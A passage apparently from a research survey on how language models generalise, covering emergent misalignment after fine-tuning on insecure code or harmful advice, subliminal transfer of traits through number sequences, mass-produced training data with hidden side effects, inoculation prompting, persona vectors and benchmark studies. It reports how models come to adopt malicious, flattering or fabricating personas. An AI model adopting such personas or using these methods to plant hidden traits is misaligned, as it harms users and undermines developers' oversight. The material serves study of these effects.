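The old bird names are very improbable if the assistant is a modern one. But they are equally probable under two other rules: a broad one, "answer as someone in the 19th century", and a narrow one, "be modern, but use old names for birds". Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the outcome in Bayesian terms, much as Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning. If D is the training data, then

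p(broad | D) / p(narrow | D) = [p(D | broad) / p(D | narrow)] × [p(broad) / p(narrow)]

The first ratio on the right measures how well the rules fit the data, and the second measures how plausible they were beforehand. Suppose that both rules give an old name nine times in ten, and that an ordinary modern assistant does so one time in ten. Each example then makes either rule nine times more probable relative to the ordinary assistant, so ten examples would outweigh initial odds of a billion to one against it. But both rules fit the data equally well, so the ratio between their fits stays at exactly 1, whether there are 208 examples or 208,000, and if the broad rule starts out 50 times as plausible as the narrow one, it stays that way.

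One example of a different kind can change this. Suppose a user asks how many states the US has, and the assistant answers 50. If the narrow rule gives that answer 98 per cent of the time and the broad rule 2 per cent, the odds shift by a factor of 49 toward the narrow rule, which almost cancels the broad rule's advantage. Real fine-tuning follows this formula only loosely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, at least three quarters of a mixed data set had to be insecure code before broad misalignment appeared. Later training on fairly few good examples reduced the misalignment considerably, even if the examples came from a single unrelated field.

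It is less obvious why the broad rule should start out more plausible, since the narrow one doesn't look hard to learn when every training prompt asks for the name of a bird. Betley, Cocola and colleagues point to GPT-4.1's pre-training data, which included many texts by people of the 19th century and presumably none by people who wrote like Victorians only when discussing birds. The model already had a way to represent a 19th-century speaker. They also trained the model lightly with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so the model probably relied on representations it already had.

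Betley, Cocola and colleagues cite some direct evidence that the narrow rule needs larger parameters than the general one. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and found that, for the same performance on the training data, models misaligned only about medicine needed parameters with a larger norm than models misaligned in general. Training therefore seems to favour the solution with smaller parameters, as Varma and colleagues proposed for grokking. Nobody has yet made this comparison for the bird names.

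Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by changing the training schedule. They fine-tuned open models on insecure code, risky financial advice and similar data, and repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which can move a network from one solution to another. None of the schedules produced a model that fitted the training data as well and was clearly less harmful elsewhere. We would expect this if the broad solution is much easier to reach, but the researchers acknowledge that their schedules may not have led to truly different solutions. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also fits this explanation. It finds that, across models and training settings, how often a trait appears outside the training domain often follows a regular relationship to how often it appears inside it.

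Studies of the models' internal activity support the idea that fine-tuning selects a kind of speaker. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to a feature, or direction in the model's activity, that represents a misaligned persona. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have raised and lowered misalignment by adding or subtracting such directions.

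These explanations all came after the results, as Betley, Cocola and colleagues acknowledge. They offer no general theory of which broad behaviour a given data set will produce. Applying the formula requires knowing the prior plausibility of each rule, which nobody can yet measure in a model. Without it, researchers can explain almost any outcome afterwards by assuming that the model learned the more plausible rule.

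### How broad is the effect?

*Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle* (2026) reports that the effect appears only for some models and data sets, and that simple changes of context remove it. This is consistent with the Bayesian explanation, in which the result depends on the particular model's prior and on any context that makes the data less surprising. Training on 208 old bird names therefore won't make every model respond as if it were in the Victorian era. Betley, Cocola and colleagues ran all their experiments on GPT-4.1 and repeated only selected ones on open models.

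Data sets with such effects are nevertheless easy to find by searching. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for data that would produce a chosen behaviour, read like ordinary training data, and give a human reader no hint of the result. They found 6,575 such data sets for eight behaviours, and many had the same effect on models of other sizes and from other developers. Because they selected for side effects, this count doesn't measure how often ordinary data would have them, but it does show that the earlier examples were not isolated cases.

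The measured rate also depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the internal activity of the model before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the centre of the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful for questions that were further away. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 settings, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Misalignment therefore does not spread evenly over every subject. The 20 per cent for GPT-4o is an average over eight chosen questions, and a different eight could give a very different figure.

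Some of the answers counted as emergent misalignment may not be examples of it either. In these studies, a language model usually grades the answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model fine-tuned on several harmless, real-world data sets also counted as misaligned under the usual method. Reading the answers showed that several types were not emergent, and the post concludes that the method overestimates the effect. This affects the exact rates more than the main finding, because models fine-tuned on secure code were tested with the same questions and the same kind of grading and showed no similar effect.

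Some traits also spread more readily than others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to display one of three characters (flattering, confidently making things up, or evil) in a single subject area, then tested them on others such as health, careers and car maintenance. All three characters carried over, but the evil one did so much less strongly than the other two. One possible reason is that chatbots already tend a little towards flattery and invention, while their developers have trained them against malice, which would make an evil assistant less plausible to begin with.

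### Changing the lesson by changing the context

Inoculation prompting is based on the idea that if a model learns the most plausible explanation of its training data, supplying another explanation should change what it learns. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and later uses the model without that instruction. With insecure code, for example, the instruction might tell the model that it is a malicious assistant. An obedient model would then write insecure code, so the model can fit the data without becoming malicious in general. The control in which users asked for insecure code worked similarly.

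*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained like this rarely show the trait by default. A model trained on insecure code with such an instruction gave no broadly misaligned answers when later given no instruction, or one to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the tendency was still there, and telling the model that it was evil brought the behaviour back fairly easily. Telling it that it wrote insecure code also brought the behaviour back to some degree, and even an instruction about writing secure code had some effect.

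The model had therefore learned a conditional rule, "be malicious when the context calls for it", with a loosely defined condition. This is an improvement for most users, who will never give such an instruction. But it protects users poorly if an ordinary instruction resembles the one from training, as the instruction about secure code did.

The method also requires the developer to know in advance which trait to name. This is easy for insecure code because the effect is now well known. But few people reading a list of old bird names would think to add "you live in the 19th century", and Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect that predicting the trait will be hard in practice.

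Developers may also want a model to learn one lesson from a data set but not another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) sets up this problem with 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. In different versions of the data, the replies are all in German, in capital letters, in verse or in Shakespearean English. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches both the style and the misalignment. The aim is to let the style, but not the misalignment, spread to new subjects. This is a stricter test than just making fine-tuning less effective.

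### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the examples so far, a person who knew the result could see the connection in the training data. Old bird names are associated with the 19th century, and 666 with evil. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case with no apparent connection, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. It would name the cat as its favourite animal, and might open a reply with "Purrfect!"

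The effect appeared between a teacher and a student that began with the same parameters. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why that could matter. Its output on number tasks is 2a + b, and its fondness for cats is 3a. Raising the teacher's a by 0.1 raises its fondness for cats by 0.3 and its number output by 0.2. The student, which still has the original parameters, then trains to match the teacher's number output. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, raises the student's a by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 and its b by 0.02. Training only on numbers has therefore raised its fondness for cats by 0.12.

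The same holds for larger models, as long as the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters and J the table of slopes that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. The teacher's outputs shift by JΔ, and a student that trains to match them moves its own parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The product of this step with Δ is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the outputs are about, the student can't move away from the teacher, and it usually moves towards it. A student with different starting parameters has different slopes, so the argument no longer applies. If its fondness for cats depended on some third parameter, for example, the same numbers would leave it unchanged.

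This explains how such a transfer is possible, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. There, the student was trained for many steps, and only on numbers sampled from the teacher, not on its exact outputs. The teacher's trait also came from a prompt, not from a change in its parameters.

Subliminal learning challenges the idea that models learn what their training data mean. In the Bayesian account, a model in effect infers what kind of speaker would produce its examples, using the same associations a human reader might use. The numbers are technically evidence that the teacher loves cats, since a cat-loving teacher is slightly more likely to produce them. But only a network whose own numbers would shift in the same way if it loved cats can use that evidence. The data never mention cats, so filtering out such mentions would not prevent the model from learning the preference.

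How general the effect is remains uncertain. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues found it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect results from the LoRA method of fine-tuning. If so, it is weaker evidence about what networks learn in pre-training, though it would still matter to the many developers who use LoRA. This explanation is hard to check on the models where the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

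## Do learned rules hold on inputs unlike the training data?

A network can learn the intended rule from its training data and still fail to apply it to inputs unlike that data. It may handle some kinds of difference but not others.

| Difference | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of known parts | "jump", "walk", "walk twice" | "jump twice" |
| Greater length | Commands that take up to 22 actions | A command that takes 25 |
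| Changed surface details | A word problem about picking fruit | The same problem with other numbers or an irrelevant remark |
| New kind of task | Many other tasks | A game whose rules and goal the player has to discover |

### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network trained on "John loves the girl" might not be able to handle "the girl loves John". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) ran a similar test on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the leading method for machine translation at the time. Its data set, SCAN, has 20,910 commands that use 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For "jump around right", the network has to output a right turn followed by a jump, four times.

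After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the others right. Training on just 4 per cent, about 840 commands, still gave a score of about 93 per cent. The networks clearly hadn't just stored whole commands. But with a random split, nearly every part of a test command also occurs somewhere in the training data.

Lake and Baroni then held back every command that combined "jump" with other words. The networks still saw "jump" on its own, in about a tenth of all training presentations, and they saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the "jump" combinations right. When Lake and Baroni held back combinations of "turn left" instead, the best network got 90.3 per cent right. The networks probably did better on "turn left" because a left turn also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk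 left". They had therefore seen that action in many combinations, whereas they had seen the jump action in only one answer.

The internal activity of one network that failed on "jump" supports this explanation. Its vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction. The command closest to "jump" had a similarity to it of only 0.15. As in word2vec, a word's vector depended on the contexts it appeared in, and "jump" appeared in only one during training.

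Accuracy improved gradually with more examples. The network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining "jump" combinations right after training on eight different ones, and 88.4 per cent after training on 32. A rule with a slot for the verb, like the one Pinker and Prince had in mind, would need none of these examples. Even a network that did well on "turn left" made odd mistakes, such as getting "jump right and turn left" wrong while getting "jump right and turn left twice" right.

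Commands that take more actions were also hard. The researchers trained networks on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tested them on those that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 per cent right. When the researchers forced it to produce the right number of actions, it got 60.2 per cent, so stopping at the wrong point explains only part of the failure. Even with this help, its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent at 24 actions to 23 per cent at 48.

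Other researchers soon qualified these results. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Loula and colleagues found more evidence of systematic generalisation when the test only rearranged familiar words, as in "jump around right", but concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones. The convolutional networks' errors were still unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

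In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation its designers wanted. They reversed the task, so that a network had to find the command from the actions, and found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version. Unlike SCAN, the reversed task can have more than one correct answer, since two left turns could come from either "turn left twice" or "turn left and turn left".

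### Training a network to combine

One remedy Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 was to train a network on many small problems with similar rules, which might push it to learn what the problems have in common. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), training a transformer on a long series of tiny artificial languages. In one language "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", while in the next the same words meant something else. Each prompt contained a few examples from one language, followed by new commands. To produce the right outputs, the network had to work out the words' meanings by in-context learning.

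People who took a test like this followed the underlying rules in about four out of five answers. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes. After similar training on SCAN, in which the meanings of words changed from one prompt to the next, it got less than 1 per cent of the "jump" combinations wrong, but it still failed on commands that needed longer outputs than those in training.

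This shows that a fairly standard network can learn to combine a new word with familiar ones. But it had practised exactly that skill thousands of times, and the practice did not help it handle longer sequences.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

Large language models train on far more varied text, so researchers have needed other ways to test them on inputs unlike their training data. One way is to change the details of a familiar problem. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 primary-school maths problems from a popular test into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The drop was small for the strongest models, and GPT-4o's average changed by less than one percentage point.

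Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Across a set of such problems, one small model's score fell by about 65 points. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, fell by about 17 points.

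The Apple researchers suspected that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The kiwi problem gives this some support, because school problems are usually written so that nearly every number is used, and a model could learn to use every number it sees. The drops in accuracy when the numbers were changed are harder to interpret. Some of the new sums may be more difficult, and a model can choose the right method and then add wrongly, as the edited model did in the problem about sheep.

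Developers have replaced all these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Such a model clearly does more than copy school solutions with new numbers. It could still be misled by an irrelevant remark, which is a different weakness from lacking mathematical ability.

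### Written reasoning outside the training data

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It could in principle help with unfamiliar problems by letting the model break them into familiar steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued that chain-of-thought reasoning works only on problems close to those in the training data.

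Researchers trained small models from scratch on letter-string puzzles so that they could control what the models had seen. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and another moves the last letter to the front. The first turns LAMP into YNZC, and the second turns that into CYNZ. The models learned to write out the steps and did well on new strings of the same kind, but they largely failed when the researchers combined the operations in new ways or changed the length of the strings. Sometimes a model wrote plausible steps that did not lead to its answer. A little fine-tuning on the new kind of puzzle was enough to restore accuracy quickly, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had matched patterns rather than learned to reason.

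The failures resemble those on SCAN, and the same caution applies. If a model is trained only on four-letter strings, nothing in its training data favours a rule that works for strings of any length. Small transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues went from recognising known tasks to solving new ones once the training tasks were varied enough. The puzzle results show that writing out steps doesn't guarantee generalisation, but they are therefore weak evidence about models trained on an enormous range of problems.

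### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which it built to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. Each task is a turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The score depends partly on how few actions the player takes. People can solve all the games, but the best frontier model at the time of release scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the foundation's launch paper.

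Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 per cent for that model in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two figures for Astra come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

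OpenAI had already found in July that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled its score. Some of the low scores therefore came from models failing to retain what they had worked out, not only from failing to find the rules. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that the headline comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. Sol's score is from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness.

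Even that smaller rise is good evidence that the failures in March did not reflect a fixed limit of this kind of model. In the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it didn't win by trying everything. ARC Prize measured the human figures on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It recorded where objects were and what each control did, in a shorthand it made up for the game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism. When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for the games, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. Researchers had to reconstruct the taxi-route model's faulty map from its routes, whereas Astra wrote down part of its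 model of the game. Notes can be misleading about how a model reaches its decisions, but in the Standard harness they are the only thing Astra carries forward, so its later moves must depend on them.

The scores alone are not enough to determine why the models improved. The news site The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain, and named specially labelled data and reinforcement learning as plausible factors. If developers trained their models on many similar games, the test games may have been closer to new combinations of familiar parts than to a new kind of task. The official score comes from private games, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions, but they could still have been trained on similar games.

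ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. SCAN tests whether a network can apply a rule from its training to a new input, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover a new rule during the test. A model could be excellent at discovering new rules and still have gaps in the rules stored in its parameters.

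More recently, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8 per cent for Astra and 27.6 per cent for the previous Fable. The model reportedly also improved on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Such tasks would be further from text than a puzzle game, but "explicitly" leaves open how much related material the training data contained.

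### Rules that come and go during training

These tests compare finished models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a blog post from May 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues report that a single model's reliance on surface patterns does not decline steadily during pre-training.

They studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open language models whose developers have published checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. They wrote tests in which a surface pattern suggests one answer and the real task requires another. In one item, the prompt contains three solved sums and a fourth to complete:

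8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, 68 − 60 = ?

The answers so far go up by one each time, which suggests 4, but the correct answer is 8. Five other tests work the same way.

| Test | Surface pattern | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Call a cheerful film review positive | Follow the prompt's examples, which call good reviews negative |
| Repeated answers | Give 83 again, as in all the examples | Solve the new equation, whose answer is 16 |
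| True or false | Judge whether a claim sounds true | Judge whether it is true: a day on Mercury does last longer than a year there |
| Trick questions | Give the first answer that comes to mind | Work out the answer |
| Hidden identity | Treat facts about a person's life separately | Infer who the person is and answer further questions |

On the test with rising answers, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The test compares the probabilities of the two competing answers, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score of 0 means the model gave the surface-pattern answer the higher probability every time. Wen and colleagues call such changes mode-hopping and saw them in both model families and on all their tests. Smaller models were more likely to follow the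 surface pattern throughout. On flipped labels for one set of film reviews, small models never scored above 50 per cent.

Researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints on distances from a city identified only by a code, on the outputs of unnamed functions, and on insecure code. The models' ability to name the city or function rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, as did their degree of misalignment. The rule a model learns in fine-tuning can therefore depend on when its pre-training stopped.

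*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, an earlier study, reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in which the loss on individual texts can suddenly rise or fall while the average loss declines smoothly.

### What might explain the jumps

The jumps seem unlikely to be measurement noise, because the same models' accuracy changed smoothly on ten ordinary data sets, including maths problems and general knowledge. Accuracy can also exaggerate small changes, since a slight shift in probability may reverse an answer, but the jumps remained when Wen and colleagues plotted the probabilities too. Failure to follow the format of the question is also an unlikely cause, because most of the tests didn't require the models to write anything.

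The jumps might also arise because gradient descent bounces from side to side as it lowers the loss, and the checkpoints were saved at different points in the bounce. To test this, the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step on a random document, and its answers hardly changed, even with a large step size. Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints made the jumps smaller but didn't remove them. These results make simple bouncing less likely, but they don't rule out every explanation of this kind, because the checkpoints in the OLMo3 example were many steps apart (20 billion tokens).

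Wen and colleagues propose that circuits compete for a model's limited capacity. Circuits for surface patterns develop early in training, and general circuits then compete with them. The data in each stretch of training determine which circuits dominate during it. This would explain why larger models, which have more capacity, do better on a given test, and why their scores fluctuate on harder tests instead.

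One experiment supports the part about data. The researchers continued training a checkpoint of the large OLMo3 on data from stretches of training in which it had moved towards the surface pattern or towards real subtraction. Each selection kept the model on the intended behaviour, while a model trained on randomly chosen data kept jumping between the two. But unlike Nanda and colleagues in their work on modular addition, the researchers didn't report looking inside the models for the competing circuits, so the competition is still a hypothesis.

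The same checkpoint often followed the surface pattern on one data set and the real task on another, so it would be misleading to describe the whole model as switching between two states. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between scores on judging sentiment and scores on judging topics was below 0.1. Paraphrases of the same reviews gave strongly correlated scores. The balance between a particular pattern and a particular task seems to be what changes.

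A few checkpoints did well or badly on most of the tests. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a good one, from 4.5 trillion tokens, and a poor one, from 4.9 trillion, on mathematics. The earlier one improved much more on science questions. After general fine-tuning, it was also better at resisting attacks that insert the beginning of a harmful answer into the model's reply. It even did better than the final checkpoint. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had found another case in which more pre-training made the end result worse. After fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests than a version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

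### A test of simplicity

Wen and colleagues also used the checkpoints to test whether simpler solutions generalise better. They calculated five measures for each layer of each checkpoint. Four estimate how complex the model's activity or gradients are on the test questions, for instance by how many independent directions the activity uses. The fifth measures how similar the gradients are for different questions. They then checked whether each measure rose or fell with the probability of the correct answer.

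The average correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, but the researchers had picked the best layer for each measure, and random numbers treated the same way gave 0.4. On some data sets a measure's correlation reached 0.7 to 0.9, while on others it showed no relationship. In certain layers the expected relationship was reversed, and activity that used more directions went with better generalisation. Checkpoints that generalised well could have either simple or complex activity. The researchers conclude that no single account of simplicity describes pre-training.

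This is evidence against using these measures to choose a model, but weaker evidence against the theory behind them, because none of them is the description length in the compression bound. Mingard and colleagues could measure the complexity of a whole function only because their networks had 128 possible inputs, and nobody can do that for a language model. The tests are also unusual because the surface pattern is often the simpler rule. "Add one to the last answer" is shorter to describe than "work out the sum", and both fit the three examples in the prompt, so a bias towards short rules could lead to the wrong answer.

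## Can behaviour in new situations be predicted from training data or weights?

Developers can accurately predict a model's average loss before they train it, but predicting how the model will behave in situations unlike its training data is much harder. For example, none of the simplicity measures that Wen and colleagues tried could reliably identify the checkpoints that generalise well.

### Scaling laws

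A scaling law describes how a language model's average loss on new text falls as the model and its training data grow. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to their losses, and use the formula to estimate the loss of a much larger model. If α is 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the second term. A term of 0.4 for a model with 100 million parameters would fall to about 0.2 at 1 billion and 0.1 at 10 billion.

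The formula predicts the average loss on text like the training data, and rare behaviour hardly affects that average. Suppose one token in a million determines whether a model gives a harmful answer, and the loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 5. The average loss rises by only about 0.000005. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore behave very differently in an unusual case. For instance, OLMo3's sudden jumps between checkpoints didn't show up in its accuracy on ordinary tests.

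### Accuracy before memorisation

The course of training provides more information than the final loss. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, fine-tuned models on maths problems with written solutions. Several models got nearly all the training problems right by the end but differed widely in accuracy on new ones, so final training accuracy predicted that poorly.

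A correct solution can be written in many ways. If a model reaches the right answer in its own words before it can reproduce the training solution, it has probably learned something about solving the problem. The researchers count a solution as memorised once its perplexity falls to a chosen threshold. The pre-memorisation accuracy for a problem is the model's best accuracy on it before that point, or its current accuracy if that is lower. Here is an invented example with two training problems:

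| Problem | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% right | 70% right | 100% right, memorised | 70% |
| B | 0% right | 10% right | 100% right, memorised | 10% |

The model ends with perfect accuracy on both problems, but its average pre-memorisation accuracy is 40 per cent, so the method predicts that it will get about 40 per cent of new problems right.

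Kang and colleagues tested how well pre-memorisation accuracy predicts accuracy on new problems. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of maths problems, varying the step size, the length of training and the amount of data. The measure accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new problems. On one of the sets, its correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.98, while three earlier measures had correlations no stronger than 0.72, positive or negative. Answers to training problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy were also more fragile, as accuracy fell most on these problems when the researchers began the model's solution with a harmless phrase such as "We know that".

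These predictions are for new problems from the same source as the training problems. The researchers also chose the memorisation threshold that gave the best match with test accuracy, although one to three training runs were enough to set it for other runs on the same model and data. The method can't predict anything about a fine-tuning run until someone has carried it out. It is useful for deciding which problems need more training examples, but it can't reveal that a model trained on maths will behave oddly in a conversation about politics.

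### Predicting change from internal activity

In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as flattery. Researchers collect the model's activity when it displays the trait and when it doesn't, and take the difference between the two averages:

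v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To screen a training example, they measure how far its reply lies along this direction compared with the model's own activity:

score = (h_training − h_model) · v / ‖v‖

If the training reply scores 3 for flattery and the model's usual reply to the same prompt scores 1, training on many such replies would probably make the model more flattering. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparing these scores can flag examples that a language model misses when it screens the text. Developers can also add the persona vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to change the parameters in that direction. Like inoculation prompting, both uses of persona vectors require someone to name the trait in advance.

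Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use a sparse autoencoder to predict how much fine-tuning on one subject will change a model's performance on others. They first put solved examples from the training data in the model's prompt and find the 100 features whose activity changes most. This stands in for fine-tuning, and in one test 57 of the 100 were also among the 100 that changed most after actual fine-tuning. They then take questions from another subject and measure how much solved examples from that subject change the same features:

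score = average over questions of Σ (h_with − h_without)²

where the sum runs over the 100 features, and the two values of h are a feature's activity with and without the examples. A high score means that the second subject depends on features that the fine-tuning is likely to alter.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 817 maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B's performance fell by 9.8 per cent in engineering but only 0.2 per cent in law. Across subjects, the scores correlated with the size of the actual changes at above 0.7, and tests with training data on code and health gave similar results. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half the variation. In the maths experiments, however, the researchers used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation.

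The score predicts the size of a change but not whether performance will rise or fall. This mattered little in the maths experiments, where nearly every subject got worse. The method also worked poorly for reinforcement learning, which provides no example solutions to put in the prompt. When the researchers used the features that had actually changed, the correlation was strong again, so the method's weakness was in predicting which features would change.

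### The geometry of representations

A theory from SueYeon Chung's group at Harvard's Kempner Institute connects generalisation with the overall arrangement of a network's activity. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, describes its formula, which predicts how well knowledge transfers to new tasks from four measurements:

- how closely the activity tracks relevant features of the environment
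- how many independent directions the activity uses
- how separately it represents different features, such as an object's shape and size
- how well it separates those features from irrelevant variation.

The theory successfully predicted performance in two types of artificial network and in recordings from rats and monkeys. It also predicts that activity varies along few directions when examples are scarce and along more as experience accumulates. The researchers saw this trend in artificial networks and in rats.

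The four properties can trade off against one another, so two networks may generalise equally well for different reasons. This might explain some of the inconsistent results with complexity measures in language models, since using fewer directions could help at one stage of learning and hurt at another, but nobody has shown that it does. The formula predicts only how well a network will do on a task, so a developer who saw a low predicted score still wouldn't know what the network would do instead.

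### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuning

Putting examples in a prompt is an easy way to approximate fine-tuning on them, but it can fail in the cases that are hardest to predict. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme point out that emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when the same examples are in the prompt. They tried to train a model to close this gap.

The researchers used 100 data sets of slightly harmful advice, each on a different subject. To make one training example, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on, say, career advice and recorded its answers to questions about finance. They then gave the original model some of the career advice in its prompt, asked it the same finance questions, and trained it to give the recorded answers. After training on enough pairs of subjects, the model should answer as a fine-tuned copy would, even for data that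 nobody has used for fine-tuning. They trained on pairs from half the subjects and kept the other half for testing.

For a model with 4 billion parameters, the predicted answers were about as harmful as the real ones, and closer to them than the predictions of any simpler method. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the method did worse than a guess that ignored the fine-tuning data. The harmfulness of the smaller model's answers depended almost entirely on the question rather than the fine-tuning data, so the method had little to predict.

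It is no longer surprising when a model trained to give harmful advice on one subject also gives it on another, so the researchers looked for harder cases. They tried nine from the study of old bird names, along with others involving historical figures, broad personas and reversed facts. They couldn't reproduce any truly surprising behaviour in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one partial success, a model fine-tuned to use the former German names of Polish cities named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The trained predictor, which had practised on unrelated subjects, answered Belgium and Montenegro.

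The researchers suspect that their models were too small. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide some support for this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where they found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues found thousands of data sets with surprising effects by searching with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. These data sets could provide the missing test cases.

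### Forecasts from reading the data

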